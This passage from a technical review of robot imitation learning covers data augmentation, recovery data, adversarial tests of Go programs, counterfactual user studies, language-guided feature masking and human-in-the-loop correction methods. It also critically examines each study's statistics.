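An experiment on two of these fifteen tasks tested the method's two parts separately and together. Under the combined changes, success was 15% with neither part, 33% with the contrastive loss alone, 55% with generated backgrounds alone and 68% with both. Success reached 75% with hand-marked outlines in every frame, which suggests that better masks would help further. But with only 20 rollouts per task, a difference such as 68% against 75% could easily be due to chance. With a poor mask, an edit can erase the target, which may teach the robot to grasp empty space.

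The amount of augmentation also mattered. When the first robot stacked bowls, Wang and colleagues found the best results with about five generated demonstrations for each real one, and success dropped quickly beyond fifteen. They suggest that too many edited images move the training data too far from the real task.

The hand-drawn boxes give the software a small amount of human guidance about what matters for the task. But a person draws them before any failure occurs, and a wrong box would apply to every recording of that task.

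### Letting the policy choose what to protect

Zhuang and colleagues' method, RoboSaGA, avoids hand-drawn boxes. It computes a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the features that the policy's visual network produces. It then blends the training image with an unrelated photograph or pattern, keeping more of the original where saliency is high. If x is the training image, x₀ the unrelated one and s the map, the result is

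x* = s · x + (1 − s) · x₀

The map never exceeds 0.8, so even the most important pixels receive a faint overlay.

Zhuang and colleagues compared this with random cropping alone and with two common additions to it. Colour jitter changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Random overlay blends in another image at half strength everywhere. The table gives the average drop in success rate, in percentage points, across four tasks and three types of policy. The baseline is a policy trained with random cropping and tested in the original simulated setting.

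| Change | Random crop | With colour jitter | With random overlay | With RoboSaGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 39 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Lighting and shadows | 56 | 33 | 9 | 5 |
| Background | 72 | 64 | 26 | 19 |
| Distracting objects | 48 | 46 | 22 | 10 |

Colour jitter recovered most of the performance lost to lighting changes but very little of that lost to new backgrounds or objects. Minimal sample distance predicts the same pattern for image classifiers, since altering brightness and hue closely imitates a change in lighting but doesn't add an object. Shadows fall between the two because they darken only parts of an image, while colour jitter alters the whole image.

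Random overlay helped with all four changes, perhaps because a half-transparent photograph imitates several of them at once. The photograph alters local brightness, covers surfaces with new textures and adds the outlines of unfamiliar objects. The comparison with colour jitter isn't entirely fair, since Zhuang and colleagues added colour jitter only in 50 extra rounds of training at the end. That may partly explain colour jitter's weaker performance on backgrounds.

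A separate experiment shows why the strength of the overlay matters. Completely replacing the low-saliency parts of the image reduced the loss from distracting objects to 6 points, but the policy still lost 55 points under new backgrounds. Random overlay lost 31 points with distracting objects and 21 under new backgrounds. Replacement trains the policy to ignore anything away from the target, but always shows the target in its original surroundings. RoboSaGA combines both effects and lost 6 points with distracting objects and 13 under new backgrounds.

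On a physical robot that picked up a toy and put it in a cup, policies trained with random cropping lost 71 points on average under new backgrounds and objects. Those trained with random overlay lost 18, and those trained with RoboSaGA lost 5. The difference between the two overlay methods is uncertain because the test covered one simple task with 20 trials per condition. Random overlay also adds almost no computation, while calculating saliency for a batch can take longer than training on it. RoboSaGA reduces that time by storing old saliency maps and refreshing only a tenth of each batch.

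RoboSaGA protects whatever the policy already relies on, which may be a weakness. If the policy has learned to locate a mug by a mark on the table, the saliency map may preserve the mark in the training images, and the policy may keep relying on it. Zhuang and colleagues found that the maps didn't always match human expectations. For example, saliency moved away from a metal nut as the robot lifted it. They suggest that the policy was using other information by then, such as the arm's position. An unexpected map therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, but a person couldn't easily tell from the map whether it was one.

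### Recovery data without a demonstrator

The methods so far change what the robot sees. *RESample* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses compounding error by adding recordings in which the robot goes off course and recovers. It runs the trained policy and, at moments such as grasping or placing, identified by slow arm movement and an active gripper, samples several possible continuations from the policy.

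A second network, called the coverage function, scores how well the original demonstrations support each action. The method looks for a continuation that starts with low scores, indicating an unfamiliar situation, and ends with high scores, indicating a return to familiar behaviour. It then checks that the robot can execute the sequence, adds the recording to the training data, and trains the policy on the combined dataset.

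On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, this raised the average success rate of Diffusion Policy, a widely used behaviour-cloning method, from 77.0% to 89.0%. Stronger models gained less, with π0 rising from 90.9% to 92.9%. π0 gained most on long tasks, from 79.8% to 87.4%, which is consistent with the theory of compounding error. But Diffusion Policy gained slightly more on tasks about spatial relations than on long tasks. On four tasks with a physical arm, Diffusion Policy's success rate rose from 40.0% to 56.3%.

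These results are hard to interpret. After augmentation, Diffusion Policy scores 89.0% on the spatial tasks in the main results table but 76.5% in a second experiment that apparently uses the same policy and tasks. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average from 89.0% to 85.9%. In the second experiment, adding the policy's ordinary rollouts reached 74.8%, so choosing the recordings carefully added less than 2 points. The augmented policies also received further training, and Xue and colleagues don't describe giving the original policies the same amount.

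The policy performed best when generated recordings made up 20% of the training data. A smaller share contained too few recoveries, and Xue and colleagues think a larger share diluted the clean demonstrations.

RESample's training data closely resembles its tests by design, because the same policy produces the mistakes in both. This is a sensible way to reduce compounding error, but the tests didn't introduce new camera views, objects or lighting. RESample can also only make existing recoveries more common, so it depends on the policy recovering by itself at least occasionally. A person who intervenes can demonstrate a recovery that the policy would never find.

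### Opponents that search for gaps

In games, researchers can also train an opponent to search for situations that the training data missed. Go programs are a good test because the strongest ones easily beat the best human players, so their failures are unlikely to come from a general lack of skill. Earlier work had found that KataGo, one of these programs, could still lose to a weak opponent that used a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and fails to detect that the opponent is about to capture it.

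*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first added hand-built positions based on known attacks to KataGo's training. The second repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it. The third replaced the usual type of neural network with a different one.

Some of these defences worked well against known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all of them. Most of the reliable new attacks were also cyclic and differed from the earlier ones only in the details. Training on examples of the weakness taught the programs to handle those examples, but did not teach them the general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger.

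The first two defences resemble augmentation because they add situations that someone expects to cause trouble. The program can work out good moves for a new Go position by playing on from there, whereas an edited robot recording has to reuse an old action. So the lack of correct labels, which limits augmentation for starting poses and moved objects, can't explain this failure.

The Go test is also much harsher than putting a robot in a new kitchen. Each attacker could play the defended program many times and learn which positions it handled badly, whereas lighting and furniture don't adapt to a robot's weaknesses. The results show that augmentation can leave large gaps close to the situations it covers, but not how often a robot would encounter such gaps in ordinary use.

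## User studies: people say which features matter

A designer who chooses augmentations has to guess which features a future user will care about. The user knows which features matter, but may not know which one made the robot fail. Peng and colleagues, who came up with the glass mug example, built a framework called Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation, after its three stages. Software looks for the feature behind a failure, and the user says whether that feature should matter.

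### One failure, one demonstration, one question

The robot first attempts the task in the new scene, and the user says whether it succeeded. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once. Software then edits the starting scene until the unchanged policy acts as the user did. The resulting rollout is a counterfactual demonstration, which shows how the policy would have behaved if the scene had been different.

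The search works on a list of features. Let Φ(s)ᵢⱼ be the value of feature j for object i in scene s, such as "blue" for the colour of the goal. An image editor can change any entry and redraw the scene to match. The software looks for the edit Δφ that solves

minimise Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s′)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s_cf)ᵢⱼ], subject to |a_cf(t) − a_h(t)| < ε at every step t

Here s′ is the scene where the robot failed and s_cf is the edited scene. The bracket equals 1 for each entry that differs, so the sum is the number of edits. The user's action at step t is a_h(t), and a_cf(t) is the policy's action in the edited scene. The software searches for the fewest edits that make the policy's actions match the user's.

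In the simplest of the three simulated domains, an agent crosses a small grid to a coloured goal. Suppose it has learned from ten demonstrations to reach a red goal, but wanders off when the goal is blue. The user demonstrates the right path. The software then redraws the goal in green, yellow and red, and the policy follows the user's path only when the goal is red. Changing blue to red is a single edit, so it is the smallest possible.

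The user now sees the failed run with the blue goal and the successful run with the red one. If the task is "go to any goal", the user should answer that colour is irrelevant. The software then copies the user's demonstration in every available colour, with the actions unchanged, and fine-tunes the policy on the result. If the task is "go to the blue goal", the user should answer that colour is relevant, and the software trains the policy on the original demonstration alone. The process repeats until the user stops reporting failures.

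The search space grows quickly. In VIMA, a simulated tabletop where an arm puts one object on another, a scene can hold four objects, with 29 possible shapes and 81 colours. That allows 432 edits to a single feature and almost 79,000 to a pair of features, before counting added or removed objects. Peng and colleagues searched by brute force, with a shortcut that first checked whether an object's presence affected the policy. They acknowledge that brute force may not be practical elsewhere. When a task has several steps, the search also needs a simulator, because the policy's second action depends on the outcome of its first.

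The matching rule is also strict. If a user reached the goal by a different but equally good route, the search would reject an edit that had fixed the policy. The study avoided this problem because an oracle program supplied the demonstrations, and its paths probably resembled those in the training data.

### What the participants could diagnose

Peng and colleagues ran a pilot in VIMA in which five people each judged which features mattered in five tasks, without seeing any counterfactuals. None identified the right set more often than chance. Two people listed too many features. For "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", they added the colours of both objects because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three listed too few. For "put the object on the blue pan", they named the goal's colour but not its shape, because they didn't imagine the goal being anything other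 than a pan.

Listing too few features is a worse mistake than listing too many, because the software may vary a feature that matters if the user leaves it out. Extra features only mean that the user has to give more demonstrations.

For the main study, 20 people came to a laboratory at MIT. Each judged 12 tasks across the grid, VIMA and Minigrid. In Minigrid, a game, the agent uses a key to open a door on the way to a goal. A third of the tasks changed a feature of an object, a third added a distracting object, and a third made another kind of change, such as moving the goal. Participants named the feature that had caused the failure and judged whether it should matter for the task.

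Participants were significantly more accurate when shown counterfactuals than when shown only the failed behaviour (p < .001 in each domain). The difference was largest in VIMA, which has by far the most features to choose from.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the counterfactual shows the participant the same scene with one thing changed. Naming the feature is close to spotting the difference between two pictures. For "other" shifts, the search found no valid edit and the correct answer was "none", so the missing counterfactual was a strong hint. The result does show that people can read this kind of explanation, but their diagnosis added no new information because the software had already found the feature.

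Participants' judgements about relevance are information the software lacked. When the task depended on the changed feature, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time. Their answers also differed significantly depending on whether the feature mattered to the task. However, the experimenters assigned the goals, so participants were applying an instruction they had just read. Someone with a real mug might be surer of what they want, or might never have thought about whether a glass counts.

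### An unclear design

Peng and colleagues call the study "between-subject", meaning that different people see different conditions. But in their procedure, each participant answers questions based on the failed behaviour, then sees a counterfactual and answers the same questions again. They report 240 responses, which equals 20 people times 12 tasks. This total is consistent with each person answering once per task, or answering twice with both answers counted as one response.

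The repeated question seems more likely, given the 79% figure. Eight of each person's tasks could have either a relevant or an irrelevant feature, and the experimenters made half of them relevant. That gives 80 answers if everyone saw the counterfactuals and 40 if only half of the participants did. Sixty-three out of 80 rounds to 79%, but no whole number out of 40 does. This reasoning doesn't hold if the 79% is an average of separate percentages for the three domains.

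If everyone answered twice in the same order, some of the improvement could come from a second look. Showing some people the failed run again, without a counterfactual, would have measured this. People did so badly in the pilot that a second look probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The significance test also treats all answers as independent, although each person gave a dozen or more, so the p-values are probably too small.

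### What the fine-tuning results add

The next experiment asked whether better answers produce better policies. It used only shifts where the changed feature was irrelevant, and compared four ways of augmenting the demonstration:

| Condition | What the software varied |
|---|---|
| No feedback | Features chosen at random |
| People without counterfactuals | The right feature as often as these participants had named it, otherwise a random choice |
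| People with counterfactuals | The same, at these participants' higher accuracy |
| Oracle | Always the right feature |

Peng and colleagues tested each fine-tuned policy on ten sampled tasks and found that more accurate feedback made fine-tuning more efficient.

The middle two conditions didn't use anyone's actual answers, only the accuracy rate in each domain. If q is that rate, the expected success rate is roughly

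P(q) = q · P_oracle + (1 − q) · P_random

Suppose the oracle condition reaches 80% success and random augmentation reaches 40%. Then 50% accuracy gives 60% success, and 90% accuracy gives 76%. Higher accuracy must produce a better policy on average whenever the oracle beats random choice. The experiment therefore shows that choosing the right feature beats choosing at random, but it doesn't separately test people's help.

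The experiment also lacks a condition in which the software varies whatever feature its search found, without asking anyone. Every feature was irrelevant, so this approach would have matched the oracle whenever the search was right. Asking the user can only help when some of the features are relevant.

Whether asking users leads to fewer mistakes than augmenting without asking depends on how often the feature matters and how often users are wrong. Let r be the share of failures where the feature matters, and m the rate at which users call an irrelevant feature relevant. Augmenting without asking is wrong in a share r of cases. Given the 79% rejection rate, asking is wrong in a share 0.21r + m(1 − r). If r is 20%, asking leads to fewer mistakes as long as m is below about 20%. If r is 5%, m has to be below about 4%. This count understates the value of asking, because varying a feature that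 matters does more damage than failing to vary one that doesn't.

The study provides little evidence about shifts outside the feature list. Participants could flag such a failure as "other", but the framework then has only the single demonstration to learn from. A third of the tasks were of this kind, and they involved moved objects, where reusing the old actions would have been wrong anyway. The list must also contain every colour the editor can draw, so a designer with the same software could have varied all of them before the robot was deployed. The user only chooses among known features, and even that choice is coarse, because the framework can't represent a preference such as "blue and green are fine, but red isn't".

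According to *A faster way to teach a robot*, a news article from MIT's computer science department, training with the framework took less of a person's time. The experiments, all in simulation, measured how efficiently the policies used demonstrations, not how long people spent studying counterfactuals. The article lists real robots as a next step.

### People editing text

Research on text classifiers includes a larger test of whether people's knowledge of features improves robustness. Here, editors change the words that determine a text's correct label, so that the label changes too, whereas Peng and colleagues change an irrelevant feature and keep the action the same.

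Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. If horror films tend to get bad reviews, a classifier trained only on the original reviews may learn that "horror" is a negative word. Adding the edited reviews pairs every bad review of a horror film with a good review of the same film, so "horror" no longer predicts the label. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, while those trained on both sets did well on both and relied less on mentions of genre.

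But the edited reviews come from the same process as the edited training data, so models may do well on them partly because the two are similar, as with image corruptions. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran a harder test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models trained with human edits generalised no better to other datasets than models trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and they were sometimes less robust on specially designed challenge examples.

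Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The features that people edit are reliable, but people leave other reliable features unedited. Suppose a worker changes "excellent" to "dreadful" in the review "an excellent film, and I've already seen it twice" and leaves the rest alone. The phrase "seen it twice" now appears once with each label. If workers do this consistently, the model learns to ignore a phrase that would have helped on other reviews. Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen misleading correlations already in the data.

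The three people in the VIMA pilot who listed too few features made a similar mistake, naming what came to mind and missing the rest. The text results therefore suggest that a person's correct answer about one feature can still make a robot's policy worse if the software treats everything the person didn't mention as irrelevant. Peng and colleagues' framework is safer in this respect because it queries the person about a specific feature and varies only that one.

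More varied edits seem to help. In DISCO (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a large language model writes the edits and a second model filters out bad ones. Smaller models trained on the remaining edits were about 6 percentage points more accurate on stress tests and 2 points more accurate across other datasets than models trained without augmentation. Part of this modest gain may come from having more data.

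### Letting a language model choose the features

Some judgements about relevance don't depend on the user. Almost anyone would agree, for example, that a bowl's colour doesn't affect whether it can hold water. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use a language model to make such judgements.

Their method, language-guided abstraction, starts from a description of the task, such as "bring me something that holds water". Software lists the objects and colours in the scene, and GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether each type of object or colour matters. The software then produces an image mask in which the relevant objects are ones and everything else is zero. The policy learns by behaviour cloning from the masks, with the loss

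E ‖ π(f̂(s, ℓ)) − a ‖²

where s is the camera image, ℓ is the task description, f̂ produces the mask, and a is the demonstrated action. The policy never receives the words themselves.

Masking makes a policy ignore irrelevant features more reliably than augmentation does, because it removes irrelevant objects, such as a hairbrush on the table, from the policy's input. In principle, this works even for objects that never appeared in the training images, but only if the software recognises them and the language model correctly classifies them as irrelevant.

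Eighteen people specified the relevant features for VIMA tasks under two conditions. In one, they typed the features into a file by hand. In the other, they corrected answers that GPT-4 had already filled in. Correcting took significantly less time than writing from scratch (p < .001). Half of the participants started with each condition, so practice can't easily explain the difference.

Across 13 tasks, policies that used the language model's features performed about as well with human corrections as without them. All the feature-based methods needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary behaviour cloning. Peng and colleagues still recommend a human check when stakes are high or preferences are personal. Their tasks couldn't show much benefit from one, because three of the researchers had defined the right answers for phrases like "something to drink water out of", which are the sort a language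 model understands well.

They also tested four of the tasks with new colours or an added distracting object. Policies trained on masks were more robust than a behaviour-cloning policy trained on DART's noisy demonstrations. DART is a weak baseline here, because errors hardly compound when the robot picks up and places an object in one command, and its noise doesn't vary colours. Random recolouring would have been a better comparison. The simulator also supplied perfect outlines of every object.

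When the software ran on a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, it had to find the outlines itself. The researchers recorded one demonstration of bringing fruit and one of throwing away a drink, then changed the target object and added clutter. They report that the robot completed both tasks consistently, but they don't give a success rate. Most failures came from the captioning software, which sometimes found an object but couldn't describe it well.

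### Noticing a preference nobody mentioned

The mask becomes dangerous when the task description leaves out something the user cares about. If the description is only "throw away the can", the language model may mask a laptop on the table as irrelevant, and the arm may then swing across it.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, look for such gaps by comparing demonstrations. Suppose the user moves the can directly to the bin in one scene but detours around a laptop in another. After masking, both scenes contain only the can and the bin, so they look the same. If the two motions differ by more than a set threshold, something the mask removed must have mattered to the user.

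The software then gives the language model both scene descriptions and prompts it to list preferences that could explain the change, with a probability for each. It measures the model's uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p. If "avoid electronics" gets 90% and two alternatives get 5% each, the entropy is 0.39. If all three get a third, it is 1.10. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would act on the 90% answer in the first case and ask the user in the second. A request such as "pick up my favourite object" should also lead the robot to ask, since a language model cannot determine which object that is.

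This takes less of the person's attention than asking about every failure. Peng and colleagues report that the method captured people's preferences in simulation, in a user study and on a Spot robot. But the probabilities come from the language model, so if the model is confidently wrong, the robot doesn't ask. The method also can't detect a preference that no demonstration has revealed. If the user never worked near a laptop, the two motions wouldn't differ, and the robot would be in the same position as it was with Ana and Ben.

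### Questions about what demonstrations leave out

Several newer methods learn a reward function instead of a policy and let the robot plan from it. They usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ

where Φ₁ might be how upright a cup is, Φ₂ its distance from a laptop, and the weights θ how much the user cares about each. This separates the question of which features matter from how much they matter. Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, argue that the robot has to settle the first before the second. Methods that learn both together often produce rewards that depend on misleading features.

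Demonstrations can suggest which features a robot should ask about. Suppose someone carries a cup of coffee across a desk five times. The cup always stays within two degrees of upright, but its distance from the laptop varies between 5 and 40 centimetres. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a paper from May 2026, treats the cup's angle as well taught and its distance from the laptop as neglected, perhaps because the person was concentrating on not spilling. The robot then explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a user study with a real Franka arm, these requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than random requests or passively collecting more data.

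But a feature also varies when the person doesn't care about it. The colour of the desk mat might differ in all five recordings, and no one should have to answer a question about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) therefore has a language model remove irrelevant features first, then focuses its questions on relevant features that were poorly demonstrated. It asks for preferences instead of further demonstrations, because demonstrating is the hard part for the person. Standard methods start from whatever the demonstrations seemed to imply, so they have to use their early questions to correct false impressions.

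In this design, the language model judges which features matter, a task the 2023 framework left to the user. This saves effort when relevance is common knowledge. But if the model discards a mug's material as irrelevant, the robot may never ask about it, even if its owner considers glass mugs to be cups.

People can also point out which features matter while they demonstrate. *CIVIL* (2025) has them place physical markers and give spoken or written reasons along with the motion. If a cup always stands next to a bowl, a robot that sees only the motion may learn to go beside the bowl. Marking the cup shows the robot that the cup is what matters, without the robot having to fail first. However, the person has to anticipate the confusion, and three of the five people in the VIMA pilot couldn't imagine the goal being anything but a pan.

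These questions all assume that the right feature is on the list. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the feature is missing, or if the robot's version of it doesn't work in new settings, the robot may learn a completely different behaviour from the one the person wanted. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets users revise the list in ordinary language and uses demonstrations to set the weights. An owner could say "keep the handle facing me", which adds the handle's direction as a feature, and then demonstrate how long a detour the robot should take to keep it that way. The robot would still need software to measure the handle's direction from a camera image, and most of the failures on the Spot robot began with describing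 what the camera saw.

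## Robot experiments: people correct the policy as it acts

Asking people about features only works if they can describe the failure. Many robot failures, such as a gripper closing slightly too early on a towel, are hard to describe, but a person at the controls can often still correct them.

### The intervention loop

In an intervention experiment, the policy controls the robot until a person or a program detects trouble. A person then takes over and gets the robot out of difficulty while the software records the camera images and the person's actions. Training resumes on both the old and new data, and the robot runs the updated policy in the next round.

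Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues designed this loop in *HG-DAgger* (2018) because people find it hard to label actions the way DAgger requires. In DAgger's purest form, a driver gives these labels by turning a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. A common compromise is to toss a weighted coin at each time step to decide whether the car carries out the driver's action or the policy's. The wheel then works only some of the time, which feels like a delay and can lead people to overcorrect.

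HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the person either full control or none:

π_i(x_t) = g(x_t) π_H(x_t) + (1 − g(x_t)) π_N(o_t)

Here π_i is the combined driver in round i, π_H is the person and π_N is the current policy. The gate g equals 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise, and only actions taken while g equals 1 enter the dataset. The person responds to the full situation x_t, but the policy receives only the observation o_t. If the person swerves because of something the sensors missed, the policy can't learn the reason.

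Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, whose policies became unstable in the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the person's labels got worse as the policy took over more of the steering.

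Kelly and colleagues also tested the policies on a real car among simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. The published rates imply that the DAgger and cloned policies each drove only about a kilometre, so a difference of one collision is weak evidence. The researchers treat the result only as a sign that the method deserves more testing on real cars.

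A human gate depends on someone noticing danger in time. To get a possible warning signal, the researchers trained several networks together and measured how much their outputs disagreed. They set a threshold from the disagreement at moments when the person had taken over. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started with disagreement above this threshold as when it started below it. The researchers suggested using such a signal to switch control automatically, but left this for future work.

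### An automatic trigger

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) presents an automatic trigger for robots that plan several actions at a time. Such a robot can fail to grasp a towel and still continue smoothly with the folding motion. The software therefore checks whether the planned motion suits what the cameras show.

For each moment in the training recordings, the software stores a numerical description of the three camera images and the next 40 actions. Five times a second, it compares the current images and the next 40 planned actions with this memory. The visual similarity to a stored moment m is

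s(m) = min_c sim(e_c, e_c(m))

where e_c describes the current image from camera c, e_c(m) describes the stored one, and sim is higher for more similar descriptions. Taking the minimum means that every camera view has to match. Among the 16 most similar moments, the software finds the three whose recorded actions are closest to the plan and calculates the action risk:

r = (1/3) Σ_m ‖ (A − A(m)) / σ ‖

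Here A is the planned motion of one arm, A(m) is the recorded motion, and σ is the usual spread of each action. The software uses the higher of the two arms' risks. A low similarity means the scene looks unfamiliar, and a high risk means the plan differs from what happened in similar scenes.

Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations per task, held out from training. A plan fails if its similarity is in the lowest 5% of the values from those demonstrations or its risk is in the highest 5%. Some moments in a good demonstration fail too, so the software calls the operator only after two failures in a row. The policy keeps planning in the background while the operator steers. It regains control after two plans in a row pass a stricter check, which excludes the worst 30% on each measure.

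The software also tracks progress through the task, because a towel can look much the same at two stages that need different actions. While the policy is in control, the software searches for matches only from the current stage onward. During a correction, it searches the whole memory, since the operator may have completed part of the task.

Tang and Zhi tested the trigger in ten normal rollouts and ten in which they moved a box by 5 centimetres, which made the robot miss the lid. The software called the operator after every miss, returned control correctly each time, and never interrupted a normal rollout. LazyDAgger, an earlier trigger that compares the policy's action with the operator's, caught 40% of the misses and interrupted 80% of the normal rollouts. RND-DAgger, which reacts to unfamiliar states, caught 80% and interrupted 90%. Tang and Zhi set both earlier triggers by their original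 rules, so tuning them for this robot might have narrowed the gap.

Without the visual comparison, the new trigger missed every displaced box, because the planned motion still resembled a demonstrator's. The test shows that the software can detect an unexpected change, but not whether a policy trained on the resulting corrections can handle that change without human help.

### Corrections against more demonstrations

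Tang and Zhi's main experiment used seven tasks on a real two-armed robot, with 30 training demonstrations for each. One comparison policy received ten more full demonstrations per task from the usual starting positions. Two others went through two rounds of correction, in which either the operator or the software decided when to switch control. Each round kept the corrections from five successful rollouts per task, and these made up a third of the training examples. The table gives success rates over 25 rollouts without human help.

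| Task | Initial policy | Ten more demonstrations | Manual switching | Automatic switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apart a pegged object | 16% | 60% | 56% | 72% |
| Passing a wooden potato between hands | 44% | 64% | 80% | 76% |
| Folding a towel | 56% | 68% | 100% | 96% |
| Packing a towel and pegs in a bag | 24% | 40% | 36% | 60% |
| Packing a box with a lid | 8% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Sorting wooden plants | 24% | 32% | 56% | 72% |
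| Packing a towel in a box | 44% | 68% | 60% | 84% |
| Average | 30.9% | 56.0% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Added operator time per task | – | 466 s | 180 s | 123 s |

With 25 rollouts, the standard error of a single result can reach 10 percentage points, so a difference such as 76% against 80% could easily be due to chance. The averages are more precise because each covers 175 rollouts. On average, automatic switching scored 11.4 points higher than manual switching, with a standard error of about 4.2, and 24 points higher than the extra demonstrations, with a standard error of about 4.6.

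These standard errors cover only random variation between test rollouts. The paper reports one policy per task and method, so another operator or training run could change the results. Even so, the advantage over extra demonstrations is fairly convincing because it is large and appears on all seven tasks.

The advantage of automatic over manual switching is less certain. Tang and Zhi argue that people hand back control too late, so their recordings include stretches the policy could already handle. The shorter average operator time with automatic switching fits this explanation. But on the towel-in-box task, automatic switching used more operator time than manual switching (112 seconds against 83) and still produced the better policy, so shorter corrections can't fully explain the advantage.

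The savings in human time are also smaller than they appear, because the 123 seconds count only the time the operator spent steering. The two rounds together used ten successful rollouts per task. The original demonstrations averaged 33 seconds and the ten extra ones 47, so if the rollouts were about as long, watching them would take between five and eight minutes. Recording the extra demonstrations took just under eight. An operator who has to watch throughout may therefore save little time, though the recorded rollouts appear to be much more useful than the extra demonstrations. An automatic trigger might let the operator do other work until called, but Tang and Zhi didn't measure that.

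Further rounds continued to help on two longer tasks. Success at packing two towels in a box rose from 28% to 88% after three rounds, compared with 52% after extra demonstrations. Success at packing two towels and a cable in a bag rose from 8% to 48%, compared with 28% after extra demonstrations. Success on the box task also improved with two other kinds of policy, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one way of generating actions.

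### Going back before trying again

An operator who takes over can continue the task or return the robot to an earlier position and start that part again. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), operators do both, first moving the robot back to a familiar state and then completing the current part of the task. The rollout ends there because later parts would start from states that the person and the policy had produced together.

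Hu and colleagues reason that going back is usually easier to learn than doing the task. A robot can hold a hanger above a shirt in many acceptable positions, but the hanger has to enter the collar precisely. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the robot can always return for another, the chance of failing k times in a row is

(1 − p)^k

If p is 50%, three attempts reduce the failure rate to 12.5%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so retrying would not help a policy that misjudges the collar the same way every time.

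Ordinary datasets contain few examples of a robot going back to recover. Hu and colleagues examined 1% of the DROID dataset and found such recoveries in only 3.68% of the recordings in that sample. They also found few in their own HG-DAgger data, where operators mostly continued with the task.

Their policy hung a shirt on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. ALOHA Unleashed, a system from another laboratory, had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours. The two laboratories used different robots and policies, so the comparison is weak evidence about how much data the corrections saved. In a more controlled comparison on their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that their method needed at most half as much data as training on full demonstrations. It also consistently outperformed HG-DAgger.

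The data budget leaves out some of the human effort. Rollouts that succeed without help are added to the training data but don't count towards the budget, even though an operator has to be ready to step in during them.

Successful rollouts contained more recoveries in later rounds, and the success rate also rose. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the later policies had also trained on more data, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra recoveries caused the improvement.

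### Combining corrections with rewards

Imitation learning treats every correction as the right action, even a clumsy one. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses corrections to guide trial and error. Its system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot then practises, and a person takes over when it gets stuck or is about to do something harmful. Because the reward comes from completing the task, the policy can learn to do better than the person who corrected it.

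After one to two and a half hours of practice on most tasks, and six on the hardest, the policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks. A policy with a true success rate of 97% would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across the same tasks. On ten of them, the imitation policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of rollouts and a similar number of corrections. On the other two, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, they learned only from demonstrations because intervening was impractical.

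Three results on two of the tasks help separate the effect of the corrections from that of the learning method:

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Assembling a car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with corrections | 29% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning without corrections | 48% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with corrections | 100% | 100% |

The version without corrections started with 200 demonstrations, so a lack of demonstrations doesn't explain its failure. On these tasks, the robot needed both the corrections and the practice, but on the pan-flipping task, reinforcement learning reached 100% from demonstrations alone.

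Luo and colleagues also disturbed the robot during the tasks by bending the timing belt, forcing the grippers open, and moving the motherboard while the robot was inserting the card. They describe how the policies adapted or grasped again, but give no success rates for these tests. Part of this robustness probably comes from the system randomising the gripper's starting position and describing later positions relative to that start. For the policy, this is similar to moving the target, so training already included a form of augmentation.

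### Disturbing the operator on purpose

A policy has to make a mistake before anyone can correct it, and some mistakes are rare or break things. Li and colleagues, in *Robotic Data Inoculation*, instead have a person steer throughout while software disturbs the robot. If a_t is the person's command, the robot carries out

ã_t = a_t + αΔ_t

where Δ_t is the disturbance and α limits its size. The software keeps the same disturbance for half a second so that the person has time to react. This is the idea behind DART's added noise, except that a learned policy chooses the disturbance.

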